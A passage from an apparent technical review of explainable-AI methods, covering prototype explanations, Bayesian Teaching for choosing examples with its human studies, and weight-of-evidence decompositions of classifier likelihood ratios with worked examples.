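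Other artefacts were harder to find. In a network that detects enlarged hearts in X-rays, no single prototype clearly represented pacemakers, but all the prototypes had high relevance for one unit that seemed to respond to them. A shortcut that affects a whole class may not form a separate component, so the analyst has to look at the concepts the prototypes share as well as those that distinguish them.

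PCX also failed to isolate the artefact, a planted timestamp, in a vision transformer trained on images of the digestive tract. The prototypes followed medically valid features, but adding the timestamp to every test image reduced the transformer's accuracy from 93 to 42 per cent, so the network did rely on it. Pahde and colleagues note that units in the last layer of such transformers are difficult to interpret because their activations can be negative as well as positive. This case is the clearest evidence that prototypes can look reasonable and still miss an important part of what the network uses.

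Heydari and colleagues extended PCX from classification to networks that locate cars and floodwater in drone images. When they used a mixture of four components, the car prototypes were white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and a mixed group of blurry vehicles. The prototypes may divide by colour partly because the relevances came from the first block of the network, where units mostly respond to simple properties such as colour.

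In one image, the network misidentified a roof window as a white car. PCX flagged the detection as an outlier because a concept the researchers describe as the side windows of white vehicles had unusually high relevance. Such comparisons can help a user spot a mistake, but Heydari and colleagues do not measure how many false detections PCX catches or how many correct ones it flags.

Moving to a new architecture also requires new relevance rules. One of the networks has layers where one branch scales the output of another, and Heydari and colleagues chose to assign all the relevance to the branch being scaled. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes such extensions easier by propagating relevance through the record of operations that deep-learning software already keeps to calculate gradients.

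The concepts remain a weak point of PCX, which normally treats each unit as one concept. Pahde and colleagues point out that several units can respond to the same thing and one unit can respond to several unrelated things. A unit that the analyst labels "water" might also respond to glass, so the overused concept in the flamingo photograph could have the wrong name. PCX can instead use directions that combine several units, but Dreyer and colleagues consider it an open question which directions people can interpret best.

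## Choosing a few examples for a human reader: Bayesian Teaching

Explaining two classes with eight prototypes each, and five photographs per prototype, takes 80 photographs, but most people will look at perhaps four. The analyst has to choose four that let the reader predict the target classifier's answer. Bayesian Teaching chooses them using an explicit model of the reader. It calculates what the reader would conclude from each candidate set of examples and selects a set that leads to the classifier's answer.

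### Typical examples and good coverage

The simplest rule is to choose the examples nearest to the class mean. This suits a class whose members vary around one typical form, but the chosen examples tend to look alike, so each additional one shows the reader little that is new.

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, choose examples that cover the class between them. Their method, MMD-critic, measures the similarity of two examples with a kernel, which can be a function that returns 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. In a class of n examples, a set of m chosen ones gets the score

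(2/nm) × (total similarity between the chosen examples and the whole class) − (1/m²) × (total similarity among the chosen examples)

The second total counts every pair in both orders and every example with itself. The first term raises the score when the examples resemble many members of the class, and the second lowers it when they resemble one another. The highest-scoring set has the lowest maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from the class. MMD measures how much two collections of points differ.

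Suppose 60 per cent of the photographs in a class are close-ups and 40 per cent are full-length, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between them. Two close-ups score 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, and one photograph from each group scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so MMD-critic chooses one of each. The nearest-to-mean rule would choose two close-ups, because the mean lies nearer to them.

*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) extends the method by giving each prototype a nonnegative weight. In this example the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4, so the user could see how common each form is. ProtoDash can also pick prototypes from one dataset to represent another. A hospital could then choose photographs of patients who had agreed to publication to represent all the lesions its classifier labelled malignant.

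MMD-critic also selects "criticisms", which are examples that the prototypes represent poorly. In a pilot study, Kim and colleagues asked four people to assign animal photographs to one of six groups, such as red fox and kit fox. The participants were right 87.5 per cent of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75 per cent with prototypes alone and 55 per cent with randomly chosen examples. Four people are too few to rank the methods reliably. The study also does not show whether prototypes help people predict a classifier's output, because the participants were identifying the animals' true groups.

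Both rules describe a class by itself, so they produce the same pictures whatever the input is and whichever class the classifier ranked second. Poché and colleagues note that most methods for selecting prototypes do not use the model at all. When a classifier has to choose between two similar breeds of terrier, a reader needs examples that show how the breeds differ, and these may not be typical of either. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cites earlier research in which examples near a class boundary were often more informative than the ones closest to the input.

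### Choosing examples as a teacher would

Teachers pick examples that rule out misunderstandings. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the concept of even numbers. A student who saw only the examples 2, 2 and 2 would probably conclude that "even" means "equal to 2". The examples 2, 18 and 202 rule out that interpretation.

Bayesian Teaching turns this idea into a formula. The probability that a teacher chooses the set of examples D to convey the conclusion Θ is

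P_teacher(D|Θ) = P_learner(Θ|D) P(D) / [sum over all candidate sets D′ of P_learner(Θ|D′) P(D′)]

P_learner(Θ|D) is the probability that the learner reaches the conclusion after seeing D. P(D) represents any preference the teacher has in advance, such as a preference for small sets. Without such a preference, the best set is the one that makes the learner most likely to reach the conclusion.

The conclusion can be any fact about the classifier that the reader should learn. In *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021) show that MMD-critic fits the same scheme, with the distribution of a whole class as the conclusion. They also describe an earlier study in which the conclusion was the position of the class means and the teacher showed three images per class. To explain a single decision, the analyst sets the conclusion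 Θ to the class that the target classifier gave the input. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tested this version on people in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*.

### A learner who sees two examples of each class

The learner in this version is itself a likelihood model. It receives the input d with two examples of class A and two of class B, and gives A the probability

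P(A) = f(d|examples of A) / [f(d|examples of A) + f(d|examples of B)]

where f is a density. This is Bayes' rule with equal priors. If the target classifier chose A, then P(A) measures how helpful the four examples are.

Nobody can estimate a useful covariance from two examples. Probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA) gets round this by first learning, from many classes, how far apart class centres usually lie and how much the members of a class vary. It treats the centre of each class as a random draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance Ψ, the between-class variance. The members of the class then vary around that centre with a within-class variance of 1. (A linear transformation of the embedding puts the data on this scale.) Given two examples at u₁ and u₂, the density for another member of the same class is a Gaussian with

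mean = Ψ/(2Ψ + 1) × (u₁ + u₂)

variance = Ψ/(2Ψ + 1) + 1

In an example with a single axis and Ψ = 4, the A examples are at 1 and 2, the B examples are at −1 and −2, and the input is at 0.5. The learner's prior for the centre of A has mean 0 and variance 4. Precision is one divided by the variance, and the precisions of the prior and the examples add. The prior contributes 0.25 and each example contributes 1, for a total of 2.25, so the estimated centre has a variance of 1/2.25, or 0.44. The estimate itself is (1 + 2)/2.25 = 1.33, slightly closer to 0 than the plain average of 1.5, because two examples are too few to outweigh the prior completely. A new member of A also varies around the centre with variance 1, so its predictive variance is 1.44. By symmetry, B has a predictive mean of −1.33 and the same variance.

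The input is 0.83 from the mean for A and 1.83 from the mean for B. The log-likelihood ratio is therefore

(1.83² − 0.83²) / (2 × 1.44) = 0.92

so the input is about 2.5 times as likely under A, and the learner gives A a probability of 72 per cent. If the learner had treated the plain averages as the exact centres, with variance 1, the figure would have been 82 per cent. PLDA is more cautious because it allows for error in the estimated centres.

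The between-class variance also determines how much each direction affects the learner. If Ψ were 0.01, meaning class centres hardly differ along this axis, the same five positions would give A only 51 per cent. So a large difference between two pairs of photographs has little effect on the learner if it lies in a direction that rarely distinguishes classes.

### Examples that support either answer

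In the last example, a teacher who wants the learner to choose A can do better by replacing the B examples at −1 and −2 with others at −3 and −4. The learner then gives A a probability of 98.6 per cent. The input and the A examples are unchanged, but B now seems further from the input.

A teacher can also choose examples that lead the learner to favour B. With A examples at 3 and 4 and B examples at −1 and 0, the learner assigns B a probability of 89 per cent for the same input. All of these examples could be real and correctly labelled.

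Results were similar with real photographs. Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs of training images from each of two classes and combined them into a million sets of four. For a given photograph, the helpfulness of these sets usually spanned the full range from 0 to 1, so some sets would lead the learner to the classifier's answer and others to the opposite one.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the chosen examples as evidence of how the classifier works. The teacher looks up the classifier's answer and then searches for images that make that answer seem likely. The same search would usually succeed even if the classifier had chosen its answer at random. Fixed prototypes avoid this particular problem because the analyst cannot adapt them to each decision. An analyst who does choose examples for each decision could report how the learner responds to an average set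 of four examples as well as to the chosen set. If the average set leads the learner to the other class, the explanation depends on the selection.

The teacher could also use P(D) to restrict the candidates to examples above a certain typicality. That would exclude the B examples at −3 and −4 if they were unusual, but also some of the borderline examples that show a reader where two classes meet.

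### The experiment with human participants

Yang and colleagues told participants that a robot had learned to classify images and sometimes made mistakes. In each trial, a participant saw a photograph and two classes, such as barn and flagpole, and predicted which one the robot would choose. Participants received no feedback. After the researchers removed people who answered in under a second per trial, 631 participants remained, each with 150 trials.

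The classifier was wrong in 100 of the trials and right in 50. In the 100 errors, the two options were the true class and the classifier's mistaken answer, so someone who just named the object in the photograph would have mispredicted the classifier's answer every time. In the other 50, the options were the correct class and one that the classifier often confused with it.

The experiment had 15 conditions. Participants saw either the real class names or the labels "Category A" and "Category B", along with helpful examples, "random" examples or none. Helpful examples were sets that led the learner model to assign a probability above 0.8 to the classifier's answer. The researchers chose random sets with helpfulness spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them pointed the learner to the wrong answer. Some participants also saw a saliency map on every image, which marks the pixels that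 most affect a network's output. Two styles of map made no significant difference.

The main comparison was between 76 people who saw only the photograph and the class names, and 66 who also saw helpful examples and saliency maps. The last column of the table below gives the scores of an imaginary participant who always recognises the object and assumes that the classifier does too.

| Correct predictions of the classifier, per cent | No explanation | Full explanation | Assuming the classifier is always right |
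|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | 49.8 | 55.0 | 33.3 |
| Classifier right | 85.3 | 78.9 | 100 |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5 | 44.0 | 0 |

People without an explanation mostly expected the classifier to agree with them, a habit that Yang and colleagues call belief projection. They scored about 50 per cent overall, which is what guessing would give. The explanations weakened belief projection, and participants became better at anticipating the classifier's errors and somewhat worse at anticipating its correct answers.

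The overall gain of 5 percentage points depends on the unusual mix of trials. Explanations raised the share of correct predictions by 11.5 points when the classifier was wrong and lowered it by 6.4 points when it was right, so the two effects would cancel out if the classifier were right about 64 per cent of the time. If it were right 80 per cent of the time, the same rates would give 74.7 per cent correct predictions without explanations and 71.9 per cent with them. People might respond differently if they knew that errors were rare, but the experiment does not show that these explanations would help users predict an accurate classifier's answers. The explanations might still be worthwhile where missing an error is much more harmful than doubting a correct answer.

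### What the examples and the saliency maps contributed

The researchers varied the conditions separately, so they could estimate the effect of each part. The next table converts their estimates into multipliers on the odds, which are the probability of a correct prediction divided by the probability of an incorrect one. A value of 2 means the odds doubled, and 1 means no change.

| Comparison | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
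|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps against no maps | 0.57 | 1.54 |
| Any examples against no examples | 0.88 (not significant) | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Helpful examples against random ones | 2.16 | 1.06 (not significant) |

The maps accounted for the improvement in people's predictions when the classifier was wrong. For instance, a map could show that the network had given more weight to the weathervane on a barn than to the building, which suggested that it might have labelled the image "flagpole". Showing examples had no significant effect by itself, whether the classifier was right or wrong. Helpful examples were better than random ones only when the classifier was right, and people already did well in those trials.

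Many of the random sets were misleading by design, so comparing helpful examples with them makes the helpful ones look better than they would against an ordinary selection. Someone deciding whether to use Bayesian Teaching would more naturally compare it with a random sample of the class, or with the photographs nearest to the class mean, but the experiment included neither. It shows that badly chosen examples can do harm, but does not show that Bayesian Teaching works better than simpler ways of choosing them.

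The learner model only partly predicted people's responses. When the classifier was right, people did better with sets that the model rated as more helpful. When it was wrong, the model's rating was unrelated to their success. One likely reason is that the formula gives both classes equal prior probability, whereas people can see what is in the photograph. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that the classifier will output "barn", odds of 19 to 1. Examples that favour "flagpole" by 4 to 1, the minimum for a helpful set, would still leave odds of almost 5 to 1 for "barn".

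The effect of familiarity supports this reading. Seven raters judged whether they could tell each pair of classes apart. With familiar pairs, participants were better at predicting the classifier's correct answers and worse at predicting its errors, as expected if they relied on their own recognition. Examples reduced this effect. When the classifier was right, they improved predictions for unfamiliar pairs but worsened them for familiar ones. Four photographs teach something about the breeds to a person who cannot tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, but people already know what a barn looks like.

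So participants may have learned more about dogs than about the classifier from the examples. But *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection* argues that prototypes often require subject knowledge that non-experts lack, for example when the classes are letters of an unknown script. The two findings are compatible if examples work best for readers who don't know the class but recognize its visible features, such as ears and fur.

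In a separate study of 74 people, Yang and colleagues showed an image with two pairs of examples and asked which pair had influenced the classifier more. Participants chose the helpful pair over a random one 53 per cent of the time, and over a misleading one 64 per cent of the time. The preference over random pairs is statistically reliable but too small to matter much in practice. In the main task, participants completed 150 trials in about 15 minutes, or six seconds each, with up to ten images on the screen. Users who studied the examples for longer might get more from them.

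### The classifier that participants were predicting

The "robot" was ResNet-50, a standard image network, with its final layer replaced by PLDA. Yang and colleagues made this change because the original layer does not provide the densities that the learner needs. On ImageNet, the modified network ranked the correct class first for 52.9 per cent of images. For the experiment, they refitted the PLDA layer on about 100,000 training images from 100 classes and asked people to predict the refitted network's outputs.

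The learner model shared the network's weights and its PLDA parameters, including Ψ. The main difference was that the learner had two examples per class, while the target had all the training images. This setup is good for testing how people respond to examples, because any mismatch between the learner and the classifier comes from the small number of examples. But most target classifiers are not likelihood models, and the results apply to the original ResNet-50 only as far as the PLDA version gives the same answers, which the experiment did not test.

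The saliency maps, by contrast, came from the original ResNet-50. For each photograph, they marked the pixels that made the original network more likely to give the PLDA version's answer. People therefore used maps of one classifier to predict another's answers, and still became better at anticipating its errors. This suggests that the maps helped partly by pointing to the features that supported the mistaken class, which would be informative about any classifier that made the same mistake.

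An analyst could apply the method to an unmodified network by using the network's predictions as the target and PLDA only as the learner. The search for helpful examples would not change. The analyst would then need to measure how often the full PLDA model agrees with the network, because a low rate would mean that the examples came from a learner that separates the classes differently.

### Later studies

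*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested Bayesian Teaching with seven radiology residents and a medical student. The classifier detected pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, in X-rays. For each new X-ray, the participants saw four examples: a correct positive diagnosis, a correct negative one, a false alarm and a missed case. The learner was a copy of the classifier's final decision rule, trained only on those four examples. The researchers chose a set from 10,000 candidates that made this learner almost certain to give the classifier's answer.

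On average, participants correctly predicted the classifier's answer in six of eight trials. The classifier was wrong in half of the trials, so a perfect radiologist who assumed it was always right would have scored four. The participants' predictions also followed the classifier's answers after the researchers controlled for each participant's own diagnosis.

It is hard to credit the examples for this, because the study had no group without explanations and participants saw a saliency map of the new X-ray before they made their prediction. The map showed the network's calculated probability of pneumothorax at each pixel, and the classifier's answer depends directly on those probabilities. A participant could have predicted a positive answer just because the map had a bright patch.

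In another part of the study, participants decided whether they would certify the classifier for similar cases, sometimes after seeing examples and maps and sometimes after seeing maps alone. They certified it in 46 of 64 cases where it was right and 25 of 64 where it was wrong. Adding the examples made no reliable difference, though a study with eight participants could have missed a moderate effect.

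Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, returned to the problem of people's prior beliefs. They acknowledge that the 2021 learner model correlated only weakly with human responses. Their new model starts with what people predict without an explanation and updates it by Bayes' rule. The likelihood depends on how closely a saliency map resembles the regions people would mark to justify each class. Across 89 images, the model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's success at predicting the classifier.

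That study used only maps, but the correction carries over to examples. The learner's probability for A would become

P(A) = f(d|examples of A) P₀(A) / [f(d|examples of A) P₀(A) + f(d|examples of B) P₀(B)]

where P₀ is the share of people who expect each answer when they see the input alone. For a photograph of a barn that the classifier called a flagpole, the teacher would then need much stronger examples to reach the same cut-off, and might find that none exist. In that case it would be better to tell the user that examples cannot make the decision understandable than to show the most persuasive four. Measuring P₀ requires a separate group of people for every set of inputs, which makes this impractical for routine use.

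*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) used examples to teach people when to rely on a classifier and when to answer for themselves. Participants worked through nine examples, each from a different topic, and learned which topics the classifier was good or bad at. Afterwards they were better at recognising the cases they should answer themselves. But they also relied on the classifier in more cases that it got wrong than an untaught group who could see its predictions did. The examples seem to have given people a rough idea of the classifier's strengths without enabling them to spot its individual mistakes.

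### Designing a test of whether people can predict the classifier

*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) argues that prototypes are the easiest form of explanation for people without a background in machine learning. But people may not learn how a classifier behaves from an explanation that is easy to read. The usual test is simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's outputs with the help of explanations.

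*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of simulation. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and its explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output, and predicts what the model would do if the input changed. With prototypes, counterfactual simulation could show whether the reader has identified the right feature. For example, a reader who thinks the model predicts "flamingo" because of the bird's colour should expect a different prediction when the colour changes.

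In forward simulation, the researcher has to hide the classifier's answer, or participants could read it off the screen. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) withheld it during the test for this reason. Hiding the answer is not enough for Bayesian Teaching, though, because the teacher uses it to select the examples. A participant can often recover the answer by asking which pair looks more like the input, even if they have learned nothing that would apply to another photograph.

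The procedure in *ConSim* (2025) can avoid this. Participants first learn about the task, then study inputs with the model's predictions and, optionally, explanations, and finally predict the model's outputs for new inputs. If the new inputs come without explanations, the examples can help only by teaching something general about the classifier. An analyst could compare groups that studied no examples, random members of each class, the examples nearest to the class means, and examples chosen by Bayesian Teaching. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a simpler design for a driving program, comparing 25 people who saw prototypes with 25 who did not. This design can show that prototypes help, but not whether the method of choosing them matters.

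Researchers should score cases where the classifier is wrong separately from cases where it is right, as Yang and colleagues and Borycki and colleagues did. A single average can hide that an explanation has merely made people trust the classifier more or less. The share of cases where it is wrong should also match its real error rate, or researchers should reweight the average to match that rate.

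Because studies with people are slow and expensive, some researchers use a large language model as the participant. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model that is good at the original task can predict an accurate classifier's output without using the explanation, simply by giving the correct answer. The human participants did much the same when they assumed that the classifier would recognise a barn. A control run without explanations would reveal this, but the analyst still could not infer from the language model's gain how much a person would gain from the examples.

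## Splitting the likelihood ratio into evidence from each feature

A doctor who reads that a patient resembles earlier flu cases more than earlier colds will want to know in what respect. The patient may have a high temperature like the flu cases, or may only be a similar age. A reader who sees only examples has to guess, and can guess wrong, like the viewer who thought a decision depended on colour when it depended on shape. We can use the log-likelihood ratio to find out which features matter because it splits into a sum with one term per feature.

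Each term is only as easy to interpret as its feature. A doctor could not interpret a term for coordinate 317 of an embedding, so most methods of this kind fit class densities to named inputs, such as symptoms, or to blocks of pixels. The resulting explanation is easier to read but, as with raw pixels, less closely tied to the target classifier.

### The chain rule and naive Bayes

For an input x with three features, the chain rule of probability gives

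p(x₁, x₂, x₃|A) = p(x₁|A) × p(x₂|x₁, A) × p(x₃|x₁, x₂, A)

Dividing by the same product for class B and taking logarithms turns the likelihood ratio into a sum:

log [p(x|A) / p(x|B)] = log [p(x₁|A) / p(x₁|B)] + log [p(x₂|x₁, A) / p(x₂|x₁, B)] + log [p(x₃|x₁, x₂, A) / p(x₃|x₁, x₂, B)]

Each term measures how much better A predicts a feature's value than B does, given the features already counted. The equation holds for any densities and any order of the features. If the features are independent within each class, the earlier features drop out of the later terms, leaving the naive Bayes sum:

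log [p(x₁|A) / p(x₁|B)] + log [p(x₂|A) / p(x₂|B)] + log [p(x₃|A) / p(x₃|B)]

The Gaussian class densities from the earlier sections split in the same way. In a Gaussian class with covariance matrix Σ, the density of z₂ given z₁ is also Gaussian, with mean μ₂ + (Σ₂₁/Σ₁₁)(z₁ − μ₁) and variance Σ₂₂ − Σ₂₁²/Σ₁₁. If Σ₂₁ is zero, z₁ doesn't affect the density of z₂, and the two versions agree.

### Weight of evidence

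The statistician I. J. Good popularised the name "weight of evidence" for the log-likelihood ratio. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, built an explanation method on it. In these terms, the log form of Bayes' rule from the first section is

posterior log odds = prior log odds + weight of evidence

The method shows the user a bar for each feature's share of the evidence and shows the prior separately. The separation matters because people, including experts, often neglect how common a class is when they judge its probability.

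Good showed that, up to a constant factor, the log-likelihood ratio is the only measure of evidence that depends only on the two likelihoods, determines the posterior once the prior is known, and adds up over pieces of evidence. As a rough guide, the method's tutorial treats log ratios below 1.15 (a likelihood ratio of about 3 to 1) as not worth mentioning and those above 4.61 (100 to 1) as decisive.

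Suppose a program distinguishes flu from colds by three symptoms, and a patient has all of them. The table gives invented frequencies for each class. Sneezing is independent of the other two symptoms within each class, and colds are four times as common as flu.

| Share of patients, per cent | Flu | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 80 | 20 |
| Chills | 65 | 13 |
| Fever and chills together | 60 | 10 |
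| Sneezing | 30 | 60 |

Fever is four times as common in flu as in a cold, so if it comes first it contributes log 4, or 1.39. Among patients with a fever, 75 per cent of those with flu also have chills (60/80), compared with 50 per cent of those with a cold (10/20), so chills add log 1.5, or 0.41. Sneezing is half as common in flu and contributes −0.69. The total is 1.10, or a ratio of 3 to 1 in favour of flu. But the prior log odds are log(1/4), or −1.39, which brings the posterior log odds to −0.29. The probability of flu is therefore 43 per cent, and a cold is still more likely.

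### The order of the features

If chills come first instead, they contribute log(65/13), or 1.61. Fever then adds only 0.18, because most patients with chills have a fever whichever illness they have.

| | Fever first | Chills first | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 1.39 | 0.18 | 1.39 |
| Chills | 0.41 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Sneezing | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Total weight of evidence | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.30 |
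| Probability of flu, per cent | 43 | 43 | 71 |

(Some columns are off by 0.01 because of rounding.)

Both orders give the same total, but readers would name fever as the main reason from one chart and chills from the other. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest ordering the features by known relationships between them, at random, or by weight. Sorting from the largest weight down would put chills first here and make fever look almost irrelevant, although fever alone favours flu by 4 to 1.

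In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) average each feature's share over all possible orders of the features. This gives fever 0.78 and chills 1.01, which still add up to their joint weight of 1.79. Each average is a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly among contributors. Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of order, but an exact calculation requires the evidence for every subset of the features, and ten features already have 1,024 subsets.

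Sudjianto and Burakov show that if every feature is given the weight it adds when it comes last, the sum of the weights can be smaller or larger than the total. If a loan file records the same missed payment twice, each record adds nothing once the other is known, so both get a weight of zero even though the missed payment is informative. The sum is too large when two features are informative only together. Suppose each is a fair coin flip and the class depends on whether they match. Each flip then gets the full weight when it comes last, so the sum is twice the total.

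Grouping related features avoids part of the problem. If fever and chills form a single group called "temperature", the group has a weight of 1.79 in any order. Sudjianto and Burakov group a borrower's card balance, credit limit and utilisation in this way, because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit. The user then can't see which feature in the group mattered, but the evidence often doesn't provide a unique answer.

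### How naive Bayes counts evidence twice

Naive Bayes avoids the order problem by ignoring the correlation between features, so it counts shared evidence more than once, as a model with a diagonal covariance matrix does. It multiplies the ratio of 4 for fever by the ratio of 5 for chills to get 20, although the two symptoms together are only 6 times as common in flu. The error raises the probability of flu from 43 to 71 per cent and changes the diagnosis.

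Naive Bayes can also miss evidence completely. In the example with two coin flips, each flip's outcomes are equally likely in both classes, so both naive Bayes terms are zero even though the pair is informative.

*A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) limits double counting with a cap. A vision-language model lists the behaviours it finds in a home video, and a fixed formula adds up a log-likelihood ratio for each kind of behaviour. Signs of difficulty in social communication tend to occur together, so the sum of their log-likelihood ratios is capped at 1.5. The system classified 86 per cent of 43 videos correctly, compared with 72 per cent for always answering "no autism". A cap prevents the worst overestimates but does not recover the joint evidence. In the flu example, a cap of 1.5 on fever and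 chills would replace an overestimate of 3.00 with an underestimate, since the correct figure is 1.79.

### Ruling out classes in stages

With a hundred possible diseases, the evidence for flu against all the others combined is hard to interpret. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore rule out classes in stages, for example by explaining first why the disease is viral rather than bacterial, then why it is flu rather than another virus. If the classes have no natural grouping, the algorithm looks for the split with the most evidence, minus a penalty for uneven splits. The algorithm needs about ten stages for a thousand classes. Finding the best split is hard, because even 20 classes allow more than half a million sets that contain the predicted one.

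In one of the paper's examples, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) assigns a news article to the "business" section.

| Stage | Prior log odds | Weight of evidence | Posterior probability, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business, social media or world, against entertainment, lifestyle or tech | 0.03 | 1.96 | 88 |
| Business or social media, against world | 0.02 | 3.74 | 98 |
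| Business, against social media | 1.00 | 0.92 | 87 |

The three probabilities multiply to 75 per cent, which is the forest's probability for "business". Uncorrected naive Bayes densities over more than fifty correlated features would be very unlikely to match it. The tool's code includes a setting for correcting the total, so it apparently takes the total from the forest and uses the densities only to divide it among the features. This makes the total match the forest's, but the individual bars can still count evidence twice.

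Grouping the classes also makes the evidence depend partly on the class priors, because a group's density is an average of its members' densities, weighted by how common each member is. If strep throat became more common among bacterial infections, the evidence that a sore throat provides for "viral" over "bacterial" would change, even if the symptoms of each disease stayed the same.

### Estimating the weights for a black box

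Most classifiers do not calculate the densities used in these formulas. For a black-box classifier, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues fit a density model once to inputs grouped by the classifier's predictions, then reuse it for every explanation. A kernel density estimate may be enough when there are few features. For images, they suggest neural networks built for density estimation. They use naive Bayes when even these networks are impractical.

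*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) describes the method's first version, which used such a network for handwritten digits. The network predicted each image in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels. The researchers trained it to predict the blocks in many random sequences to reduce the effect of order. In one example, the blocks that gave the most evidence for 4 or 9 over 3 or 7 covered parts of the digit that would be unusual in a 3 or a 7.

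If inputs are grouped by predicted class, the exact likelihood ratio of a complete input would be infinite, because a classifier always gives the same input the same label and so no input belongs to both groups. The weights on the chart are finite because the fitted densities are smooth. An analyst can avoid the infinite ratio by counting each input partly in both classes, in proportion to the classifier's probabilities.

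Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested how much data the estimates need. They trained a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier on 1,000 artificial examples so that they could calculate the true weights, then treated the classifier as a black box. They estimated the weights with a second Gaussian naive Bayes model, fitted to separate examples. The errors shrank as the sample grew and increased gradually with the number of features.

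This is the best case for the method because both models make the same assumption, and it is true of the classifier. The researchers acknowledge that the test measures error from limited data but not from using the wrong kind of density. Even with unlimited data, the naive Bayes total in the flu example would stay at 2.30 instead of 1.10.

A calibration check can detect such errors. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) argues that a modelled log-likelihood ratio counts as a weight of evidence only if it matches how much more often that value occurs in one class than in the other. Inputs given a ratio of 10 to 1 for A over B should be ten times as common in A as in B. Patients with all three symptoms get a ratio of 10 from naive Bayes but are only three times as common among flu cases as in the other class, so the model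 fails the check. Passing would support the total ratio, but the check doesn't test how that total is divided among the features.

The second test measured robustness, since an explanation should not change drastically when the input changes slightly. The researchers searched near each input for the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input, and treated a ratio near 1 as ideal. On all but one of the benchmark datasets, the ratio for weight of evidence was on average at least as close to 1 as the ratios for LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score how features affect a classifier's output.

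However, the classifier was again Gaussian naive Bayes, for which the weights have an exact formula. The comparison with 1 also depends on the base of the logarithm. Switching from natural to base-2 logarithms would multiply every weight, and therefore every robustness value, by 1.44 without changing the explanation. The result suggests that the weights are reasonably stable for simple classifiers, but it is weak evidence that they are more stable than LIME or SHAP.

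### Studies with people

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners while they used the tool on the news classifier. The sessions averaged 1.7 hours and began with a tutorial. Seven of the ten struggled with prior class probabilities. Participants spent a third of their tutorial time on these, but most then ignored the priors or used them incorrectly. They could still answer later questions where the priors mattered, perhaps because the tool also displayed the final class probabilities.

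Some participants confused a negative weight with a negative feature value, which led two of them to give wrong answers. Seven correctly explained how the classifier had ruled out groups of classes, and one described the stages as a "story of how the prediction was made". Participants switched between single features and groups, with no clear preference for either.

The study shows that specialists can read these charts after some training. It did not compare the charts with another method, and the researchers marked answers against a key based on the tool's output. A participant could therefore get full marks for accurately reading a chart that misrepresented the forest.

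*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, tested whether the evidence improves decisions. In it, 302 people judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for all three price levels but no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them. In the table, over-reliance is the share of the model's errors that participants followed, and under-reliance is the share of its correct predictions that they rejected. The Brier score measures the error in participants' stated probabilities, so lower is better.

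| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Over-reliance, per cent | 73.9 | 54.2 | 53.3 |
| Under-reliance, per cent | 17.8 | 41.3 | 24.4 |

Hiding the prediction seems to have caused the drop in over-reliance, since both groups that did not see it followed about the same share of the model's errors. Among people who could not see the prediction, showing evidence for every class reduced under-reliance from 41 to 24 per cent. In a follow-up with 95 people who wrote down their reasons, participants who saw evidence for only one unnamed class often ignored it and relied on their own knowledge of houses.

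These results support showing evidence for the alternatives, but they do not show that weights of evidence work better than another kind of explanation, because all three groups saw them. The advantage also depends on the model's error rate. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the group that saw every class would lose its lead over the group that saw the prediction once the model was right more than about 76 per cent of the time. The model was a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier, so the weights described its calculation exactly, but an exact description can still make a wrong prediction persuasive. For one expensive house, the evidence pointed so clearly to a medium price that every participant in the follow-up who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium.

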